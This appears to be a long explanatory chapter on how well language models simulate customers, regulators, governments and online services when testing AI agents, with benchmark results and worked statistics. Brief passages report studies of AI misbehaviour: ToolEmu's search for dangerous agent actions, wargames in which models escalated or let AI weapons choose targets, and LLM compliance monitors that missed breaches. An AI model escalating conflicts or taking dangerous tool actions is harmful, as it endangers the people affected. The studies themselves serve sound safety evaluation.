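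A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

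The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent therefore has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and process the return. When the simulated customer has no more requests, it ends the conversation and a program checks the result. The agent passes if the database shows the bottle returned and nothing else changed, and if the agent's messages contained both amounts.

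This check is quick, needs no human judge and accepts any conversation that leads to the right result. However, it misses some mistakes. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The check also requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues tested each instruction with an agent and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity left. This excludes customers whom real shops also have to serve, those who don't quite know what they want.

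Yao and colleagues also measure reliability by repeating each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding in all of k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has an estimated 75% chance of succeeding once and a 54% chance (15/28) of succeeding twice out of two. The same model plays the same customer each time, so the measure may overstate how reliably the agent would serve different people who want the same thing.

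### The same tasks with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 US adults to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It passed more when most of the general-purpose models simulated the customers, and up to 77.8% with some of them. If the shop used an agent to settle its 1,200 complaints and the results followed the same pattern, a simulation with the 77.8% pass rate would predict about 270 failures, but the shop would get about 440.

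To measure how closely each model resembled the people, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100:

- communication style, such as length and politeness
- information pattern, or how much customers reveal and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of uncertainty
- reaction to errors, such as anger, accusations and changes of plan
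- task outcomes, calculated as 100 minus the calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty
- ratings, or how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is how often a behaviour occurs among simulated customers and H is how often it occurs among people, the score is

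2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's did. The score is 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 × 100, or 6.7, where an exact match would score 100. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two rates, a simulator can lose many points over rare behaviour. Rates of 1% and 2% score 67, while 50% and 51% score 99.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a fairer target than 100 because no two groups behave identically.

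### What made the simulated customers easier to serve

Simulated customers were much more polite. GPT-4o used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, while people used them in 15.3% of theirs. Politeness alone probably doesn't help an agent much, but the simulated customers also gave more information, and gave it sooner. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those. The simulated customer gave them in full sentences and added, without being asked, that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns. The person took eight, and one of the person's replies was only that they weren't sure.

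Real and simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent retrieved the wrong booking. The person just kept replying "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. Across all its conversations, GPT-4o changed its plan or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted these changes by matching words in every message, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so the figures only roughly measure how customers respond to errors.

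Not every difference makes the agent's job easier. For example, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. The researchers call the overall effect an "easy mode", which is consistent with the higher success rates, but they didn't test how much each kind of behaviour contributed.

### Ratings and the database check

Simulated customers can also rate the agent after a conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed. Its rating of overall performance was higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But it was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as completed, so a company couldn't correct the model's ratings by subtracting the same amount from every answer.

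People often disagreed with the database check too. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some disagreement is reasonable, because an agent that correctly refuses a refund passes the check even though the customer doesn't get the money. Later audits also found some faulty tasks in the benchmark. The comparison between people and simulators is still useful because both faced the same tasks and check, but the 63.6% success rate isn't the share of customers who would have been satisfied.

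### Better models and better prompts

More capable models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while Google's much newer and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's models were an exception. Their scores tended to rise with general ability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions.

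The index can also rank the wrong simulator first for a particular purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 percentage points, the same as the error between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest on the index but had an error of 11.9 points. If the shop only wants to know how often its agent will succeed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like the better choice, even though it sounds less like a customer.

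The researchers tried to correct the simulator's behavior with a new prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
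| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to reveal information, as intended. But it overcorrected on uncertainty, and the simulator predicted the agent's success less accurately than before. A developer who checked only for politeness and early disclosure would have concluded that the simulator had improved. The test covered one prompt on a small set of tasks, so another prompt might work better.

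### People in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, passed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by roughly 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Two developers testing the same agent could therefore report scores almost 9 points apart because they used different customer models. The newer model may have seen the benchmark in training, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of its greater ability.

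They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted 4 of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level.

They measured the simulator with the calibration error,

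Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. At the hardest level, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants and never with simulated customers. At the level where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of the US participants. If the two levels have equal weight, the calibration error is

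(30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points

The average success rates across these two levels are 34.9% with people and 30.0% with the simulator. They differ by only 4.9 points because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. Opposite errors don't cancel in the calibration error, which was 15.1 points over all six levels for US participants.

#### Why the hardest tasks looked harder in simulation

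At the hardest level, the simulation understated the agent's success, whereas the study with 451 people found that simulated customers generally inflated it. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. The hardest level contains only tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate there is 0% by definition and could not overstate the agent's success with real people.

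Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of completing a task with any customer, real or simulated. It will fail five simulated runs in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The researchers would then put the task in the hardest level and find that the agent succeeds with 30% of people. The simulated success rate would look 30 points too low, even though the simulator matched real customers perfectly. The opposite happens at the easiest level, where the simulated rate is 100% and the rate with people can't be higher. Some of the 15.1 points may therefore be due to chance. A new set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would help show how much.

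Averaged over all six levels, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants, so simulated customers were again somewhat easier to serve. The Carnegie Mellon researchers reduced the sorting problem by basing each task's difficulty on the combined results of all their simulators.

#### Differences between groups

The sorting affects every group of participants in the same way, so it can't easily explain differences between groups. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The simulator's average of 50.0% was within a point of the actual rate for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second.

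The gap in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The gap was largest, at 19 points, among participants aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

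In the other countries, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers of the same age.

Changing the prompt had mixed results here as well. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. With only five runs per task, some of these changes may be due to chance. Changing the politeness instruction moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty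 level, but repeating the five runs with the same prompt would move a task with a 50% chance of success to a different level about three-quarters of the time.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was more often responsible. A developer who relied on simulated failures would probably spend too much time fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little helping it deal with customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

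### The people were playing roles

Participants in both studies were playing customers from written instructions, so they had no real air purifier to return or refund to lose. Someone whose own money was at stake might argue for longer, or give up and phone the shop.

Role-playing can also make people harder to serve. A participant may misread the instructions, while a real customer usually knows which item they want to return, even if they forget the order number. Misread instructions may have caused some of the failures that the researchers blamed on customers. But the Carnegie Mellon researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which people had played the part badly, and this may have removed some confusing behaviour that real customers would also show. The true gap between real and simulated customers could be larger or smaller than either study found.

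Each study also had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether testing with simulated customers would identify the best of several agents. If simulation raises every agent's score by 10 points, the best one still comes first. But an agent that copes badly with missing information would gain more from simulated customers who volunteer everything, and it might overtake a better one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* therefore recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

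### Shoppers with aims of their own

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of real shopping on Amazon instead of role-playing. The records cover 31,865 sessions by 3,526 people who had agreed to the data collection. In each test, a language model sees the current page and everything the shopper has done so far in the session. It must then predict the shopper's next action, which can be clicking on a particular item, typing something in and submitting it, or leaving.

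The best model working from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the exact action 11.86% of the time. This score understates the model's ability, because a page may contain dozens of links and a shopper could reasonably click on several of them. But the test is easier than a full simulation in that the model always continues from what the real shopper did, so its mistakes don't accumulate.

Whether the session ends in a purchase is closer to what a shop needs to know. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines precision and recall:

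F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1 scored an F1 of 20.0% at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. About 14% of all the sessions did. If the share was the same in the test sessions, a program that always predicted a purchase would be right 14% of the time (precision) and miss no purchases (100% recall), for an F1 of about 24%. A smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained on shopping records did better, with an F1 of 33.9%, and predicted the next action correctly 17.3% of the time. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

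These shoppers were using a website, not talking to an agent. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had customers and their digital twins use the same AI shopping assistant, Amazon's Rufus. It compared their purchases, conversations and ratings, and concluded that the twins approximated people's behaviour but with important gaps.

### Handing over personal information

An agent that serves customers often has to ask for personal details. The simulated customers in τ-bench gave theirs readily, but in other settings models are too guarded. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 studies of people's attitudes and behaviour into 30 tests for language models. One of the original experiments found that people disclose more sensitive information when they have explicit control over what gets published, but some simulations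 showed the reverse. In another test, simulated people whose personas described a general attitude to privacy gave false information almost every time, whether or not the page linked to a privacy policy. When the personas were written for that situation, 100 out of 100 simulated people gave false information without the link and 21 out of 100 did with it, close to the published effect.

The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100, and larger or newer ones weren't reliably better. They scored lowest on tests of behaviour, where the average of 56 is weak under the paper's formula. The behaviour score depends on the ratio between two conditions, such as the share of people who disclose something on a casual-looking page divided by the share who do so on a formal one. A ratio of 1, meaning the page makes no difference, already scores 50. A ratio of 2 scores about 58, and full marks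 require a ratio of at least 100. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in people, so some simulations' behaviour scores above 95 may reflect exaggerated effects.

Li and colleagues think current simulations may be useful for suggesting concerns that customers might have, but not for estimating how many would share their details. Their tests involve a single decision, so they don't show whether a simulated customer who refuses at first would agree after the agent explains why it needs the information.

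### Scripted stakeholders

Changing the simulator can change an agent's score by 9 points, and one solution is to write the customer's behaviour down in advance. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FDE-Gym*, a benchmark of 95 tasks, citing the results of Seshadri and colleagues as the reason. In each task, the agent has to improve a business system for a client whose staff hold some of the information the agent needs. In one scenario, a drilling company's vice president asks for a daily summary email and a chat tool. The company's real problem is software that blames a contractor for the wrong delays, which holds up the company's compensation claims. To fix it, the agent must find the relevant contract rule, check it with an engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

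The benchmark has more than 130 such stakeholders. A small language model identifies which topic the agent is asking about, but a script fixes what each stakeholder knows, what they are mistaken about, how patient they are and what the agent must do before they reveal something. The script prevents the early disclosure that made τ-bench's customers easy to serve, and it ensures that every agent faces the same stakeholders. This design partly returns to the handwritten user simulators of 2007.

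Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less predictable than scripted stakeholders, change their minds and answer questions other than the one they were asked. A script can include such behaviour only if its author thinks of it. The benchmark's settings can also strongly affect the results. It deducts points for each message to a stakeholder, and more if the agent exhausts the stakeholder's patience. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, built systems good enough to reach the pass mark of 0.8 on 36 of the 95 tasks, but deductions reduced its passes to 9. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.56, after losing 0.14 to deductions.

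Experts chose the size of these deductions without measuring how much interruptions harm a real company. Repeating the test would give similar scores, but if real staff are more patient than the scripted staff, every run will score agents that ask a lot of questions too low. Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from human experts on the same tasks. Those results will show how well people do with the scripted staff, but not whether real staff would behave like them.

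## Can regulators and other institutions be simulated?

If 4% of the shop's customers complain and an inquiry by the consumer regulator would cost £500,000, vouchers are cheaper than refunds only when the chance of an inquiry is below 1.6%. A language model can easily be prompted to play the regulator, but an institution's simulated reactions are much harder to check than a customer's.

### How a regulator differs from a customer

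The shop can send vouchers to 500 customers and count the complaints, but it has only one regulator, which may never have dealt with a case like this. To tell a 1% chance of an inquiry from a 2% chance, the shop would need records of roughly 1,000 comparable incidents.

Several people influence whether a regulator opens an inquiry, and they may disagree. A case officer may want to open one while the lawyers doubt that the regulator has the power and the director would rather spend the budget elsewhere. A model that simulates "the regulator" as one person leaves out this bargaining. A new director may also decide differently on the same facts, which makes past decisions a worse guide. Regulators also have reasons to be unpredictable. If firms knew that a regulator ignored cases with fewer than 500 complaints, those expecting fewer would have less reason to prevent them.

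In other ways, a regulator is easier to simulate. It publishes its rules and often explains its decisions, whereas a customer who ignores an email gives no reasons. The law also limits what it can do. For example, it may have to request records before imposing a fine, and the fine may be capped. The shop could write these limits as fixed rules and use a language model only for the judgements the regulator makes within them.

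Published decisions are also useful material for simulations. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes but does not build a simulator in which several language models would debate each new government act. For instance, one model would check the act against existing law, and another would estimate its cost over time.

However, a language model can explain rules convincingly and still overlook a breach. *ReguSim* (2026) warns of this in its simulation of financial compliance, where language models act as traders and as monitors that look for breaches. The best monitor still did worse than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples and given the same evidence. Even a monitor that caught every breach wouldn't be enough to simulate a regulator, because regulators also choose which breaches to pursue, and their published rules may not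 cover that choice.

### Committees that set interest rates

Some of the most direct comparisons between simulated and real decisions involve the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It meets eight times a year and publishes its decisions and much of the evidence behind them.

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee's eight meetings of 2018. The simulated members were given the backgrounds and past views of real ones. They read economic reports, presented their opinions, debated and voted on three options. The simulated committee reached the same decision as the real one at six of the eight meetings. Individual members were less reliable, and the least accurate of those who attended more than one meeting voted like their real counterpart only 37.5% of the time.

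How good six out of eight is depends on the comparison. In 2018, the real committee alternated between leaving rates alone and raising them. Predicting no change every time would have been right at four of the eight meetings. From March onwards, predicting a repeat of the previous decision would have been wrong at all seven meetings, so predicting the opposite would have been right each time. A perfect rule is easy to find afterwards, so a fair test has to name the rule in advance.

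The test also gave the simulator two advantages that a real forecaster would not have. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so its training text may have included the decisions. The simulated members also read an internal report that the central bank releases only after five years.

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) is a larger test, covering 60 of the committee's decisions between 2000 and 2025. It used seven agents, of which two favoured higher interest rates, two favoured lower rates and three were neutral. Each agent made a prediction, saw the others' predictions and could then change its own. If they never all agreed, the majority prediction was used. This method predicted the committee's decisions significantly better than standard uses of language models did.

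The researchers left out every meeting whose decision matched the one before or after it, because they considered long runs of identical decisions too easy. Predicting the same decision as last time therefore scores zero, but another simple rule does well without any economic data. The rule is to predict no change after a change, and to toss a coin between a rise and a cut after no change. It correctly predicts all 30 decisions to leave rates alone, because each must have come straight after a change. The other 30 decisions were rises or cuts. If the committee never went directly from one to the other, these all followed a meeting with no change, and the coin would get about half of them right. That makes about 45 out of 60, or 75%. Any accuracy figure from this sample should be compared with that 75%, and it doesn't measure how accurate the simulator is at ordinary meetings.

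### Simulated governments in simulated worlds

In *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) added a simulated tax-setting institution to an agent-based model of European land use. It had to keep meat production at the starting level while demand rose for 70 years. It could raise or lower a meat tax by up to five steps at a time. It had a record of its past decisions and of how far production had been from the target, but no information that demand was rising.

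GPT-4 played the institution in four ways, and the researchers compared these with two baselines.

| Institution | Result |
|---|---|
| No policy (baseline) | Production rose to about 140% above the target |
| Best sequence of taxes found by an optimisation program (baseline) | Production stayed close to the target, but taxes jumped about from year to year |
| Explains, then decides | Peaked at 100–120% above the target, then approached it after demand levelled off |
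| Decides, then explains | Inconsistent decisions; never reached the target |
| Explains, then decides, and learns from experience | Small, steady tax rises; reached the target |
| Five roles debate, including an economist, a meat producer and an environmentalist | Cautious changes of at most two steps; missed the target, but by less than "decides, then explains" |

When it had to decide first, the model once called a tax cut reasonable while raising the tax by two steps. Zeng and colleagues argue that the versions that took small steps and waited for results acted as real policymakers often do. That agrees with theories of how governments behave, but the researchers didn't compare the model's taxes with any real government's. A human operator also checked the model's proposals and could send them back with comments.

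An anonymous referee praised the paper but objected to the claim that the model was "reasoning", saying it was producing plausible text to follow what it had already written. If so, it is unsurprising that asking for the decision first changed the result. The referee also warned that the operator could introduce bias, and that the model would lean towards conventional wisdom and be unlikely to depart from economic orthodoxy. A simulator that favours conventional decisions might do well in ordinary years but miss the unusual decisions that firms most need to anticipate.

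*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) has a similar gap. In the study, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week for most of a year, the mayor saw the number of cases and chose how much of the city to shut down, from 0% to 100%. The researchers ran each version ten times.

The mayor tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell, which the paper describes as human-like. But she was partly following her prompt, which instructed her to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. Adding a paragraph about how epidemics spread made her act earlier and cut total cases by about a third. In a city where people took no precautions of their own, averaging the decisions of ten mayors whose prompts lacked that paragraph increased cases by about a third.

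The study didn't compare any of these decisions with those of real mayors. A policy that leads to fewer cases is better, but it isn't necessarily what a real mayor would choose. If real mayors tend to act too late, the paragraph made the simulation less accurate. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that they left out legal limits, elections, lobbying and bureaucratic delays, which account for much of the difference between a real mayor's office and one sensible person.

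### Wargames with security experts

Governments rarely face the same crisis twice, so researchers have compared language models with people who play governments in exercises. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan and could choose among 21 actions over two moves. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same exercise.

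GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, meaning there was no statistically significant difference in how often they chose each one. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. But with 48 human teams, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for an action that half of them chose, so a sizeable difference can still count as a match. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels.

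The simulated teams were poor at internal bargaining. Their members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss their differences, and the researchers called this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. If a simulated regulator had the same fault, replacing its director would not change how it acted.

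The findings on whether the language models were more aggressive than the experts were mixed, although *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive. In the first move, for example, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets.

These models are now old, and later work tests newer ones in different experiments. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students' choice between 17% and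 33% of the time. The models may therefore have done no better than guessing by the second round. However, two groups of students might not agree often either, and nobody knows what the real governments would have done.

A simulated government's behavior also depends on the model used. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated crises far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching to a cheaper model could therefore make a simulated government more warlike.

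### Asking people to judge a simulated law

Simulation can also help predict what a law would do. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about harm from AI in the news media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for certain AI systems (Article 50) were in force. The researchers showed 117 pairs of stories to 234 people in the US, who rated the harm in each version.

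The average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell for harms to jobs and politics but did not change significantly for security or social cohesion.

The participants rated how harmful the stories were, but GPT-4 had decided what the law would achieve. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. If real readers ignored the label, the harm would remain, and having more people rate the story would not reveal this. Barnett and colleagues recommend the method as a first step before more expensive experiments or pilot schemes, and it seems well suited to that.

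### How to test a simulated regulator

No published study seems to have compared a simulated regulator's reaction to an AI system with what a real regulator did. Researchers have certainly built simulated regulators. *Regulator-Manufacturer AI Agents Modeling* (2024) has one that issues guidelines to ten simulated manufacturers and assesses their responses, and *Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a legislature, courts and law enforcement. A developer who wants to rely on such a system should first back-test it, which means checking its predictions against past decisions:

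1. Freeze the simulator, including the exact model, its instructions and any documents it uses.
2. Collect decisions that the regulator made after the model's training data ended. For each one, give the simulator only what was available beforehand, and don't let it search the web.
3. Choose a simple rule for comparison, such as "decides as last time", before looking at the results.
4. Count the decisions and work out how much the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

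The last step is usually the most discouraging, because there may be too few decisions to show that the simulator beats a simple rule. Suppose a regulator has made ten suitable decisions. The simulator predicts eight correctly, and the rule "decides as last time" predicts seven. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would get at least eight out of ten about 38% of the time, so the simulator's result is very weak evidence that it is better than the rule. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

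If the simulator really were right 80% of the time, it would take about 150 decisions to show reliably that it beats a rule that is right 70% of the time. A committee that meets eight times a year would need 19 years to make that many. By then the committee would have new members, and the developer would have replaced the model.

Developers can get more cases by including similar regulators or by predicting smaller steps, such as whether the regulator asks for records within a month. Both help only if the added cases resemble the decision that matters. For example, a regulator that often asks for records may still rarely open an inquiry.

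The shop can use a simulated regulator much as the emergency officials used their simulated stadium, to find problems that people can then check. The simulation might suggest that the regulator would ask why customers had to claim the voucher themselves, and a lawyer could say whether that is a real concern. The simulation can't show whether the chance of an inquiry is above or below 1.6%, so the shop has to decide for itself whether avoiding that risk is worth the extra £8,000 that refunds would cost.

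## Can tools and online services be simulated?

The payment service seems the easiest of the shop's stakeholders to simulate. It follows written rules, and developers can send it the same request repeatedly and compare the replies, which they can't do with a regulator. But an agent may use many services in a single task, and one wrong simulated reply can change the agent's later actions.

### What a simulated service has to get right

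Suppose the agent asks a simulated payment service to refund £4 of a customer's £20 payment. The service has to reply in the format that the agent's software expects and update its records to show that only £16 remains to refund. A later request to refund the full £20 should then fail.

Simulating a tool's errors accurately is as important as simulating its successful replies. *SynthTools* (2025) requires a tool simulator to return appropriate error messages for incorrect or incomplete requests, and to answer correct requests with replies that fit the current state. The exact error matters because an agent should retry after a network fault but not after learning that the customer's account is closed. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a simpler simulator used for comparison returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes.

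Limits, delays and effects on others are easier to forget. If the service accepts 100 refunds a minute, 10,000 refunds take 100 minutes. If a reply arrives late, an agent that assumes the request failed may send it again and refund the customer twice. A burst of refunds may trigger a fraud check at the customers' banks. None of these problems will appear in a simulator that approves every request instantly.

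A simulated tool's output doesn't have to match the real output in every detail. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, requires an exact match only for content the simulator could work out, such as the result of a calculation. Details that existed before the test, such as the installed version of a program, need only be plausible, and times and process numbers need only have the right form and range. For the shop, the refunded amount has to be exact, but the simulator can make up the reference number. This rule is sensible unless the agent's next step depends on an invented detail, such as how much money is left in an account.

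### Copies, recordings and invented replies

Developers can build a working copy of the service, a small program with its own database, as τ-bench does for its shop and airline. A copy applies its rules and updates its records consistently. When it fails, it has usually left out something the real service does, such as a fraud check the developers didn't know about. To test its copies fairly, *MCP-Persona* recreated the starting state of each recorded real request, so that any difference in the replies came from the copy's logic.

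Another option is to replay recorded responses. *Firefly* (2026) looks up each request in a store of earlier ones. If a language model judges the new request equivalent to a recorded one, the agent gets the recorded reply unchanged. If the two differ in a minor detail, the model adapts the recorded reply, and if nothing similar exists, the agent gets an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. Replay can't handle requests unlike any in the store. If the shop's old agent never issued partial refunds, a replay would reject the new agent's first attempt, even though the real service would accept it.

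The third approach is to have a language model invent the replies, which requires only a description of the service. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with ToolEmu. GPT-4 wrote what each tool would have returned, so the researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building the tools. People then reviewed the failures this turned up and judged that 68.8% of them would also be failures in reality. The simulation is therefore useful for finding problems to investigate, but the review didn't measure how many real failures it missed.

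### Right reply, wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as tool simulators under favourable conditions. The model received the tool's code, its current records and the agent's request, and had to predict the reply and every change to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the right answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 100 requests in each row.

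| Changes the request makes to the records | Reply exactly right | Records exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% |
| 4 | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% |

The other six models showed a similar decline, and with five changes none got the records right more than 6% of the time. But Gemini recovered to 24% with seven changes. Liu and colleagues attribute a similar recovery in their main test to requests that repeat one simple change several times.

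A refund could change five records: the order, the customer's balance, the shop's balance, the daily total and the list of emails to send. If the simulator replies "refund issued" without updating the daily total, the agent can't tell from the reply that anything is wrong. The mistake appears only later, when the simulated service keeps approving refunds that the real one would refuse for exceeding the daily limit.

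Some models also invented errors. One request added three wildlife sightings, and three models wrongly rejected it for having invalid latitudes. One of the latitudes they rejected was 38.75, roughly that of Lisbon. Another model rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

The scoring is strict. Some records include the time of a change to a fraction of a second, which a model without a clock can't predict, so some of the misses wouldn't matter to an agent. But giving the models time to reason hardly helped. On requests that change the records, the best score in the main test rose only from 23.0% to 24.7%.

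*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses more forgiving scoring, in which a language model compares each simulated reply with the real one. The best simulator still averaged only 58.7 out of 100. Simulators did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy. Web search was the hardest service to simulate, with a best score of 37.8, which is unsurprising because a model can't work out what a changing web page currently contains.

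These errors may matter less if the simulation only has to support a pass-or-fail judgement. *Gecko* (2026) uses simulated tools to check an agent's requests before they go to the real ones. A language model then judges whether the attempt would succeed. It recognised 96.7% of successful attempts when given replies from real tools and 91.3% when given simulated replies. It recognised 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases. Simulation would therefore wrongly reject about five more of every hundred successful attempts, without letting more failed ones through.

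Developers can also combine the approaches. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) requires the language model to consult real recordings and a record of the current state before it replies. The model can change only existing fields and must note when it makes something up. The shop could use ordinary code for balances and limits, recordings for common requests, and a language model for the rest.

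### Forecasting an AI system's behaviour

Developers usually simulate services to learn about the AI system that uses them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave once released to ChatGPT users. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.

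The forecast is therefore about what the AI system does, not how people or services react to it. But those reactions can affect what the system does next. For example, a model that gets an error from a web search will probably answer differently from one that gets a page of results.

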